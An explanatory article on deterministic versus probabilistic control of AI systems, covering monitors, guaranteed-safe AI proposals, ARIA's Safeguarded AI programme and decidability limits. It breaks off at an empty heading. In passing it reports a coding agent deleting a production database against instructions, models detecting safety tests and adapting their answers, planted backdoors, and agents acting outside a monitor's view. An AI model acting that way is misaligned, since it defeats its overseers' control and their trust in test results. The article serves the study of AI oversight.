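# Deterministic and Probabilistic Control of AI: Can All Behaviour Be Specified in Advance?

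## What deterministic and probabilistic control mean

Deterministic control and probabilistic control are two ways of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to follow a rule. In deterministic control, a fixed mechanism enforces the rule, as when a banking program rejects every transfer above a limit. The mechanism always treats the same case the same way, and it allows no violations as long as certain stated assumptions hold. Probabilistic control, such as a spam filter, makes violations less likely without ruling them out. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, tell it in its instructions what to avoid, or screen its answers with a second model, and they judge the result by its error rates.

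The distinction matters because most current AI systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Many also work in open environments, where nobody can list every possible situation before deployment. A lift controller deals with a known number of floors and buttons, but an assistant that reads its user's email may have to handle any message anyone sends. Some engineers and researchers want to write and prove the rules for such systems before deployment. Others expect to train, test, monitor and correct systems whose behaviour they know only statistically.

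Both camps need specifications, which are statements of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check behaviour against. "Be careful with money" is too vague to be a specification. "Send no recipient more than 500 dollars a day" is nearly precise enough, but it still needs to define when the day begins. A system's policy is the whole set of rules it has to obey. Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control* that people in reinforcement learning also use "policy" for a model that has learned certain rules.

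### An assistant with three rules

A small example from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, contains most of the difficulties. An assistant acts for a user through software tools, one of which sends email and another of which transfers money. It has three rules to obey:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not add up to more than a fixed cap in a day.
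- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Checking the cap takes only arithmetic. A program keeps a running total, $spent_{k,w}$, of the money sent to each recipient $k$ on each day $w$. Before a transfer of amount $v$, it tests whether $spent_{k,w} + v \le c$, where $c$ is the cap. If the cap is 500 dollars and the landlord has already received 300 on Tuesday, a request to send him another 250 that day fails the test, but a request to send 250 to the plumber passes. Every number in the test comes from the request or the log. Only the day needs special care, and Ray has a trusted clock supply it. The revocation rule is simpler, since a single stored bit records whether the user has withdrawn access.

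The privacy rule, by contrast, is only partly a lookup. A program can check whether the recipient's address is on the approved list, but no field in an email records whether the text contains personal data. A program can search for the pattern of a US social security number, which Baracaldo gives as a case where a concrete definition permits strict enforcement. But the same program will allow "the man in the corner bed goes home on Monday", which may identify a patient to a reader, and it may block a spare-parts order with a nine-digit part number.

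So the rule needs a judge, Ray's word for a program that scores each email and flags it when the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. The judge's false-alarm rate $\alpha(\theta)$ is the probability that it flags an email that contains no personal data, and its miss rate $\beta(\theta)$ is the probability that it fails to flag one that does. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. This is probabilistic control because the judge misses some violations, even though the threshold is fixed and a judge can give the same verdict on the same email every time.

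One option is to replace the rule with one that a program can check. A program can enforce "No email may contain nine digits in this pattern" without error, but that is not the rule the user cared about. Anyone who wants a guarantee about meaning has to make a similar substitution. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about their own verification tool in *BEAVER*. They say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation uses a checkable stand-in, and the guarantee holds relative to that stand-in.

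### Guards, monitors and what they can promise

Suppose the assistant writes a short program to pay the month's invoices. A guard checks an output or a program before anyone uses it, so here it reads the program and decides whether to let it run. A monitor checks each action during operation and can stop it. The daily cap is much harder for the guard to enforce, because the total may depend on invoices the program hasn't opened yet. The monitor only has to add the next transfer to the running total and compare the result with the cap.

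A monitor has its own drawbacks. It may refuse the sixth payment after five have already gone out. It also has to see every action and be able to stop it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states this as a condition of its results on monitors. If the assistant can also reach the bank through a browser window that the monitor does not cover, the cap does not apply to payments made there.

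A checker is sound if it never approves a violation, and complete if it approves everything that complies. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can be sound by refusing every transfer or complete by approving every transfer. Checking the running total against the cap is both sound and complete. A judge that looks for personal data is not sound if its miss rate is above zero, and not complete if its false-alarm rate is above zero. Amer and colleagues call a complete checker "permissive", and Ray calls it "transparent".

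A specification is complete, in a second sense of the word, if it settles every case that arises. The cap rule as stated leaves open whether two accounts held by the same landlord count as one recipient, and whether a refund reduces the day's total. The programmer who writes the code will decide these points, and the monitor will then enforce those decisions without error, even though the rule itself is incomplete.

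All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that something never happens, where every violation shows up in a finite record. If the log up to 3.15 on Tuesday shows 550 dollars going to the landlord, the assistant has broken the cap, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. But a clean log up to Tuesday is no evidence about Wednesday's entries, unless somebody knows more about the program than its log. As Pérez-Acle (2026) explains in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, watching a program can catch every violation but can never establish that it will never commit one.

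A requirement such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" falls outside the class. A missing confirmation may still arrive later, so no finite record can prove a breach. A monitor is also of little help, because it cannot reverse a payment already made, and blocking the payment may stop a sequence that would have complied. Adding a deadline changes this, because the log can show that the deadline was missed.

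### Repeatable, predictable and bound by a rule

People may call a system deterministic because it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, because somebody knows its behaviour in advance, or because it cannot break a certain rule. A neural network that runs without random sampling is repeatable in theory, but it may still be unpredictable, and it is not guaranteed to obey any particular rule.

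Even repeatability takes some work. A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which removes chance from the choice. Even so, when engineers sent one large model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

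The cause was other traffic on the server. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks. When the engineers substituted routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

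Other measurements fit this account. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents for clinical tasks, greedy decoding repeated exactly when the machine served one request at a time, but when it was also serving other requests, 4 of 12 test cells gave more than one answer in 20 attempts. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit number formats. Runs in the same format matched bit for bit, but changing the format changed the output for 49 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and the test. "The same input" therefore has to include the number format and the load on the server.

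An agent's behaviour also depends on the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace variation in agents to web pages, databases and clocks that change between runs. Fixing the model's random numbers does not remove this variation. For example, an agent told to "pay the plumber what I owe" reads a different inbox on Thursday than it did on Monday.

Even if engineers fix all of this, the system may still be unpredictable. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) show this with two ordinary programs in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. The first is a pseudo-random number generator, which returns the same number for the same prompt each time but is designed so that nobody can predict the number without running it. The second starts from $x = 0.534$, replaces $x$ by $\lambda(1-x^2)-1$ a very large number of times, and reports whether the result is below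 0.5. Each step is school arithmetic, yet for suitable values of $\lambda$ it is practically impossible to predict the report. They argue that statistics applies wherever the people studying software are uncertain how it will execute, and that determinism does not remove this uncertainty. They are responding to the view that statistics has no place in the study of deterministic software. Similarly, people are uncertain how a greedy language model will respond to an email that nobody has written yet, even though the model is deterministic.

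Repeatability also does not ensure that a model does what it is told. Du and colleagues also ran the programs that two of their models wrote under greedy decoding. One model's repeated runs within a number format matched bit for bit, but it solved only half of a set of programming problems and made the same mistakes in each of those runs.

Conversely, if the assistant chose its transfers by rolling dice, its behaviour would be neither repeatable nor predictable, but it still could not exceed the cap with the running-total monitor between it and the bank. Control depends on whether the enforcing mechanism is deterministic, however random the model behind it is.

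### Two forms of guarantee

Control engineers have a compact way of writing down what each kind of control promises. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe a system by the equation

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action the controller takes, $w_k$ is a disturbance from outside and $f$ says how these produce the next state. For the payments assistant, the state includes the totals sent so far today, the action is a transfer or an email, and the disturbance is whatever arrives from other people. Let $S$ be a set of safe states and $W$ the set of disturbances that the designer allows for. The deterministic guarantee, which engineers call robust, is

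$$x_0 \in S \text{ and } w_k \in W \text{ for all } k \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \text{ for all } k.$$

This means that if the system starts in a safe state, no allowed sequence of disturbances ever takes it out of the safe set. The condition must hold for all $k$ because a state can be harmless now but make later harm unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit it yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so a useful safe set excludes such states. A safety filter enforces this guarantee by checking each action that the controller proposes. It allows the action if the system can stay in the safe set afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The filter works independently of the controller, so the controller may be a learned system that nobody understands.

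The probabilistic guarantee over a run of $N$ steps is

$$\Pr(x_k \notin S \text{ for some } k \le N) \le \delta.$$

A probabilistic guarantee can limit the probability that the system leaves the safe set at any time during the run to at most $\delta$. A weaker guarantee limits only the probability of being outside the set at each step to at most $\delta$. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) warns against confusing the two. With a 1 per cent chance of failure at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole run below 1 per cent by dividing it equally among the steps, a designer has to hold each step to 0.01 per cent.

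*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) adds a third and weakest level, at which the designer only encourages the system to respect a constraint, for instance by penalising violations. Much of what developers do with language models reaches only this level. An instruction to keep personal data private, for example, doesn't set a value of $\delta$ in advance, though someone may measure one later.

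One reason to accept $\delta$ is that the stronger promise can be too restrictive. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) observes that requiring safety under random disturbances often overly restricts a robot or leaves it with no permissible action. Another reason is that knowing the probabilities can lead to a better action on average. LaValle (2020) gives an example in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* in which a robot has three actions and nature can respond in three ways. Planning for the worst case selects an action with a cost of at most 1. If the robot knows that nature's responses have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, a different action is best, with an average cost of −1, which is a gain. If the probabilities are instead 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the worst-case choice is best again, so the improvement depends on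 having the right probabilities.

Both guarantees therefore depend on a description of the world. The robust one fails if a disturbance falls outside $W$ or if $f$ is wrong, and the probabilistic one fails if disturbances stop following the distribution on which $\delta$ is based. In the payments example, $f$ is addition, so there is little to get wrong. Open environments are harder for both kinds of control, because no one has a complete $W$ or a distribution that is sure to last for a robot among people or an assistant that has to judge what an email reveals.

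### How a rule is enforced and when it is set

Baracaldo discusses a coding agent that deleted a production database even though its user had told it to make no changes. The rule was precise and given in advance, but it existed only as a request to the model, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. An access-control system that withheld the right to delete would have enforced the same rule deterministically.

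How a rule is enforced is separate from when somebody sets it. Post-hoc correction means changing a system or its rules after testing or use reveals a fault, and it is compatible with both deterministic and probabilistic enforcement.

| | Rule set before deployment | Rule set or changed after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic enforcement** | A running total blocks transfers above the daily cap from the first day | After an agent deletes a database, engineers withdraw its permission to delete |
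| **Probabilistic enforcement** | The assistant's first instructions tell it not to share personal data | Developers retrain the judge of personal data on emails that it missed |

Deterministic enforcement is often combined with later correction, and probabilistic enforcement with rules set in advance, although debates about AI control tend to pair them the other way round. A bank that discovers a fraud can lower its cap on total transfers that afternoon, and the new cap will apply to the next transfer. Retraining a model that judges transfers takes longer, and someone has to measure its error rates again.

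Separating the two questions also limits what an argument about one can prove about the other. Suppose a swindler persuades the assistant to send 499 dollars a day for a month. The user has lost about 15,000 dollars even though the monitor has enforced its rule perfectly. The loss is a reason to change the rule, but not to replace the monitor with something less strict.

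## The argument for specifying first, and the guaranteed-safe proposal

The case for specifying first begins with harms that cannot be reversed. The user who lost 15,000 dollars can lower the cap and carry on, but if an AI system helps a terrorist group make and release a deadly virus, no later change to its rules will undo the release. Two papers make this case at length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for machines that cannot act without a proof of safety, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a more general framework.

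### Five premises and a missing one

Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Nobody can undo some harms, so for these a correction comes too late.
2. Adversaries search for the failures that testers missed.
3. A system may behave differently in a test than in use.
4. A patch fixes the case that somebody found and leaves similar cases open.
5. The developer should have to show that a system is safe, and the public should not have to show that it is dangerous.

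Advocates of specifying first conclude that, above some level of risk, a developer should write down what an AI system must not do and show that it complies before anyone uses it.

The first four premises are empirical. Few people would dispute that some harms are permanent, but most software faults cause no permanent harm, so this premise limits the argument to systems that could cause it. Developers already commonly take an irreversible step when they publish a model's parameters, because they cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for irreversible release, and safety evidence before release, among the gaps in regulation.

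The premise about adversaries has good support. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. They also cite a result showing that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

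Tests can mislead even when no one means to deceive. A car that has driven a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles on the same roads, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. The system being tested may also react to the test. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety* carried a report from The Decoder that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

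The premise about patches is true only of some corrections. If developers train a model to refuse one harmful request, a reworded request may still succeed. But when engineers withdraw an agent's permission to delete a database, they block every deletion, including the ones nobody had thought of. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the same comparison in favour of proof, arguing that a proved security property removes a whole class of vulnerabilities, although formal verification can't eliminate all risks.

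The premise about the burden of proof is a judgement about who should bear a risk, so evidence alone can't settle it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare AI with medicines, which a company may not sell until it has satisfied government experts that they are safe. The comparison supports showing safety in advance, but it gives less support to mathematical proof, because drug companies rely on clinical trials, which are statistical. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a developer's case for safety may use experiments, theory or both, though they expect theory to matter more as the stakes rise. They give the example of bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. A deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

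Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument also depends on an unstated premise that developers can show compliance, to the standard it demands, for the systems people want to use. This premise is also empirical, and most critics of the proposal deny it.

### Proof as a condition of operation

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the observation that finding a proof can take enormous ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical and needs only a few hundred lines of code. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it cannot produce a valid proof of something false. People could therefore let an AI system they distrust search for a proof, and rely only on the checker.

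Tegmark and Omohundro's central tool is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea from software to machines. Computer chips would run only code that comes with a proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only when given one. In their bioterrorism example, an attacker would face this requirement at every stage, from designing the virus to flying the drones that spread it.

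Somebody has to find an algorithm, write the specification, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to do most of this work but would leave the specification to humans. They expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. AI would discover a useful method, perhaps inside a neural network, and then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

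They concede that a rule such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with rules that are easier to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for something less strict. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof or a limit on a probability. Three components produce the guarantee.

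The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A rule about output alone, such as a ban on nine-digit patterns in emails, doesn't need a world model, but a rule about consequences does, because a steering command contains no information about whether a cyclist is in the way. The specification defines the acceptable effects in terms of things the world model describes. The verifier then works out how well the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that outsiders can check.

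In symbols, let $s$ be a state of the world and $a$ an action. The world model $m$ assigns to each pair $(s,a)$ a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. For a controller $\pi$, the specification $\psi$ gives a number $\psi(\pi,m)$ between 0 and 1. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates this number, in general as a range:

$$V_\psi(\pi,m) \subseteq [0,1].$$

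The system qualifies if the range lies within a permissible set. Suppose $\psi$ is the probability that a delivery robot injures someone within a year, and the regulator allows at most one in a million. The robot passes if the verifier returns a range from zero to one in ten million, but fails if the range is from zero to one in a thousand. In the second case it fails even if it is harmless, because nobody has shown that its risk is within the limit.

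The world model gives a set of distributions so that it can leave some probabilities unspecified, mainly those of human behaviour. Nobody has an accurate and readable mathematical model of a pedestrian, but an engineer can list what a pedestrian might do without saying how likely each action is. The verifier must then check the controller against everything on the list. Like any worst-case guarantee, this leads to caution, and the car may wait a long time before passing the pedestrian.

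Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to reading the rules out of the neural network itself, because the world may be simpler to describe than the skill of acting in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can explain in that space how to play it well. Dalrymple and colleagues add that which of the two is easier in a given field remains an empirical question.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

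| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
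| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | An automated tool that hunts for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, the guaranteed-safe proposal calls for a verifier at one of the top three levels. A level 8 verifier covers the possible situations gradually, and its users know how much remains uncovered when they stop it. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is never higher than the bound. A proof that failure is impossible is the case where the bound is zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough to read.

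The definition is looser than this, because it also allows an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows. Such an estimate may still be far off when somebody relies on it. "Guaranteed safe" can therefore mean anything from a proof to a converging estimate, and a buyer would need to ask which one the seller is offering.

### A car with a rulebook

One of the paper's eight worked applications is a self-driving car. Its specification is a rulebook in which some rules outrank others, so the car might leave its lane to avoid hitting a person. The world model covers other road users and their behaviour, the shape of the road, the time of day, the weather and the rest of the car's machinery. Experts write some of it, software learns other parts from data, and much of it is probabilistic.

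The car still uses neural networks to see and plan. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend placing the requirement on the whole vehicle. An engineer can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like in every possible camera image.

Even this plan to specify first relies on monitoring during use, because the designers don't expect the world model to cover everything the car will meet. During each journey, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the car drives into a kind of weather that the model leaves out, a backup controller takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and a model that assumes less. The car can't simply switch itself off, because it still needs a controller at speed.

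All of these guarantees hold relative to the world model, including a proof with a bound of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, so that a ten-minute journey takes 6,000 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the formula gives $0.9999^{6000}$, or about 55 per cent, even if the proof is perfect. To raise the figure to 99.9 per cent, $\varepsilon$ has to fall to about one in six million. The car may be much safer than the formula indicates, since not every wrong prediction leads to a crash, but the evidence for that extra safety has to come from outside the proof.

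### Objections from physics, biology and data

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs are out of reach for the risks that advocates most want to control. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of a wider set of safety methods. He also maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library used by roughly a million developers.

His first objection is to proofs about the whole neural network. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is less of a problem for a verifier that treats the model as a black box and checks each output, which the guaranteed-safe framework allows.

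His objection to the world model applies to both. In his view, proving that a system is safe in the model only moves the problem, because an advocate still has to convince others that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

The two sides disagree most sharply over the test case of DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers that will not run without a proof of safety. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, the specification requires rejecting any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet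 know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Other critics say such a proof would need a set of rules for biology complete enough to reason from, and no such set exists. Simulating the body in detail cannot yet replace those rules. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest possible cells, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can last for years. The proof would also need data on the body's starting condition. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

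*On Controllability of AI* (2020) contains an older, philosophical version of the objection. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a general AI system safe in the real world, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. That deals with revisions to physics, but engineers also have to rely on approximations to connect one level of description to the next. Nobody works out how water freezes from quantum field theory alone, for example. Many of these approximations have been fitted to measurements, and the errors in all of them would carry over into a proof about a drone or a cell.

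### Replies, and systems designed for proof

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The second point is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, because testers assume that use will resemble the test. But it doesn't show that the guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

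Their remaining reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can learn from failed attempts, while a verifier has to account for every relevant effect of every action it approves.

The most important reply is that designers can choose to use only programs that come with proofs, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Structural engineers similarly choose shapes whose loads they can calculate. Tegmark and Omohundro build this idea into their plan. They note that it is often better to create a program and its proof together than to write the program first, and they avoid neural networks in the finished product for the same reason.

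This is a good reply when people design everything the proof covers. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted places, and hardware with a remote off switch. Even then, the physical machine can behave in ways the proof doesn't account for, and they acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

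The reply works less well for harm to things that the designer did not build. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists attack. Proving that it will never damage anyone else's computer is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown fault in a stranger's database, and the proof would have to include a description of that database. The same problem is more extreme for harm to the human body.

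Defenders also say that critics have attacked an inflated version of the DNA proposal. Checking a narrower property doesn't require simulating a human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues' simpler examples include synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, but it replaces "nothing harmful" with "nothing on this list", much as a search for nine-digit patterns replaces a rule about personal data. A list of known pathogens also has the weakness that advocates of specifying first see in patches, because it covers known cases and leaves similar ones open. The paper contains both the narrow and the broad version, and they need to be assessed separately.

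### Whether proved systems can compete

Even if proofs are possible, developers may avoid them if proved systems are worse or take longer to build. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best, so he expects that society will have to deal with the risks of learned systems anyway. He also doubts that limiting AI to a tool that writes verified software would help, because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the next action and carry out the answer.

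His doubt about explicit software applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro, who would replace the neural network with ordinary code, than to the wider framework, which can keep the network and check its output. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a company has to pay for thorough testing again with each new model, but can reuse a good specification and verification method across many models, so much of the expense comes only once.

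AI has also made proofs easier to produce. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods describes building verified software with a fleet of AI agents, and concludes that when software is built this fast, machine verification is economical and even essential to productivity. This is one expert's experience, with no claim that others would get the same result, but it weakens the old objection that verification takes expert teams years of work.

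Specifications have improved less. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules usually produces well-formed rules but often gets the meaning wrong. A correct proof of the wrong rule could then give false assurance. The survey also finds that no current approach is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to meaning without making the agent less useful.

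### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt to settle these questions is the Safeguarded AI programme, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed with £59 million. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits.

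The programme had a part to answer each of three objections. Toolmakers would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. A machine-learning team would answer the claim that a provably safe system could not compete, by training a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. Application teams would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system, by deploying one in a setting such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial.

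Dalrymple applied a fairly loose standard of proof. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, he widened the programme to include estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, as long as the method also searches for worst cases. Such estimates fall below the three levels of verifier that the joint paper describes as strong.

Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought cooperation could become rational for them if the approach would make superhuman AI agents safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

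ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine-learning work, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled this strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

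In a second change, ARIA dropped its planned funding round for physical applications such as power networks and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA says in *Safeguarded AI* that the pace of AI had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of offering such AI than a general chat service, so they lost much of their purpose once it was widely available. ARIA let the existing small projects finish. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

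Nora Ammann confirms both changes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. By then she had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become technical adviser. The £18 million has gone to the toolkit for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software. Its premise is that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can check it, and that AI can help to close the gap.

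The pivot is poor evidence about whether gatekeepers are technically possible, because ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand before anyone had tried to build the full system. The programme has also lost its planned experiment comparing a certified controller with uncertified ones. The move from power grids to software fits the critics' view that the physical world is harder to model, but ARIA's stated reasons are that results come faster in information technology and that AI is making cyberattacks a more urgent threat. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

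The pivot is more informative about the political plan. Gatekeepers protect the world from dangerous AI only if the people who control such AI agree to use them. The founding thesis expressed hope for that agreement, but two years later the programme's leaders no longer counted on getting it in time. This is a reason to doubt that guaranteed-safe AI is a complete solution, even if every technical problem can be solved.

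Ammann also takes up a practical question critics had raised about how an outsider can know that a proof is about the machine actually in use. A customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet, for example, can't see which system is answering. In the revised thesis, Ammann treats this as an open research problem, along with the question of who should decide what the specifications require. Ammann also accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

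The programme runs until the end of 2027. Theoretical work continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active team at Oxford working on certifying AI agents and another at Birmingham studying a type of proof certificate for systems that involve chance. Others in the field have moved in the same direction as ARIA. The newsletter that published *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) once had a web address based on the initials of guaranteed safe AI, and it began to focus more explicitly on AI security at about the time of ARIA's first change.

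As of December 2026, the funding call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they have considered. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. If the attackers break a correctly proved property, they will have found a way around the team's assumptions.

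## Theorems on what a checker can decide

Several theorems limit what a checker can do, however skilled its builders are. Some press summaries have presented one of them as proof that nobody can make complex AI systems safe, and a US government agency has cited another in arguing against relying on any fixed set of guardrails. Most of the theorems are about decidability. A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a number is even is a decidable question. But no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever do a certain forbidden thing, and a program of a few lines is enough to prove this.

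### A search for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden act, "opening the safe", if one breaks the conjecture. Anyone can follow each step of this program. But it avoids the forbidden act only if the conjecture is true, and mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

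Running the program doesn't establish whether it will ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle's longest run covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. A companion program, which tests the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001, so a test run can at least expose a violation.

A mathematician may one day prove the conjecture, which would show that this program is safe. But the theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

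Suppose someone had such an algorithm, $D$. We could then write a program $G$ that takes the text of any program and runs $D$ to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. $G$ loops forever if $D$ answers that the program stops, and stops if $D$ answers that it runs forever. When $G$ is run on its own text, $D$'s answer is about $G$ itself, and $G$ does the opposite of that answer. $D$ is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

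In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. It also does not cover questions about a limited number of steps, such as whether the program opens the safe within its first thousand steps, because a checker can answer those by running the program for that long.

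### From halting to harm

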